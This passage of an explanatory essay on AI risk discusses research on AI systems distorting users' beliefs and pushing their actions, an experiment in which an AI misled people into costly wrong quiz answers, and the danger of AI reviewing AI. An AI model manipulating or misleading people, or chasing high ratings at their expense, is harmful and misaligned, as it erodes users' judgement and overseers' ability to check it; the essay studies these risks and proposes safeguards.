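Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the AI might be distorting people's beliefs or values, or pushing them into actions they would not otherwise have chosen. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, though the problem seemed to be growing. Users rated these conversations higher than others. A company that trained its models to earn high ratings could therefore make the problem worse while its customer satisfaction scores rose, which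 is how Christiano expected measurement to fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

But Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported in 2025 that an AI model changed people's quiz answers more often than human persuaders who were paid to succeed. It did so even when it argued for the wrong answer and agreeing lost people money. The human persuaders had no special training and the stakes were small, so the experiment does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. It does show that an AI system need not be superhuman to mislead someone who is trying to answer correctly.

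The danger grows if people also use AI to check AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect some automated decisions to become too complex for officials to review without more AI. A reviewing system from the same developer might share the faults of the system it checks. Kehoe's guinea pig experiment had the same problem, because dust from the cans had reached the animals meant to be unexposed.

AI could also help people find slow harms sooner, for example by comparing millions of health and employment records, more than any team of researchers could read. On balance, though, this last difference makes AI more dangerous than the four products, because AI can damage the judgement people need to benefit from the other differences. The best protection is to keep some measurements that no AI system can influence, such as unaided exams, payroll records and regular surveys that people design and carry out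 themselves.
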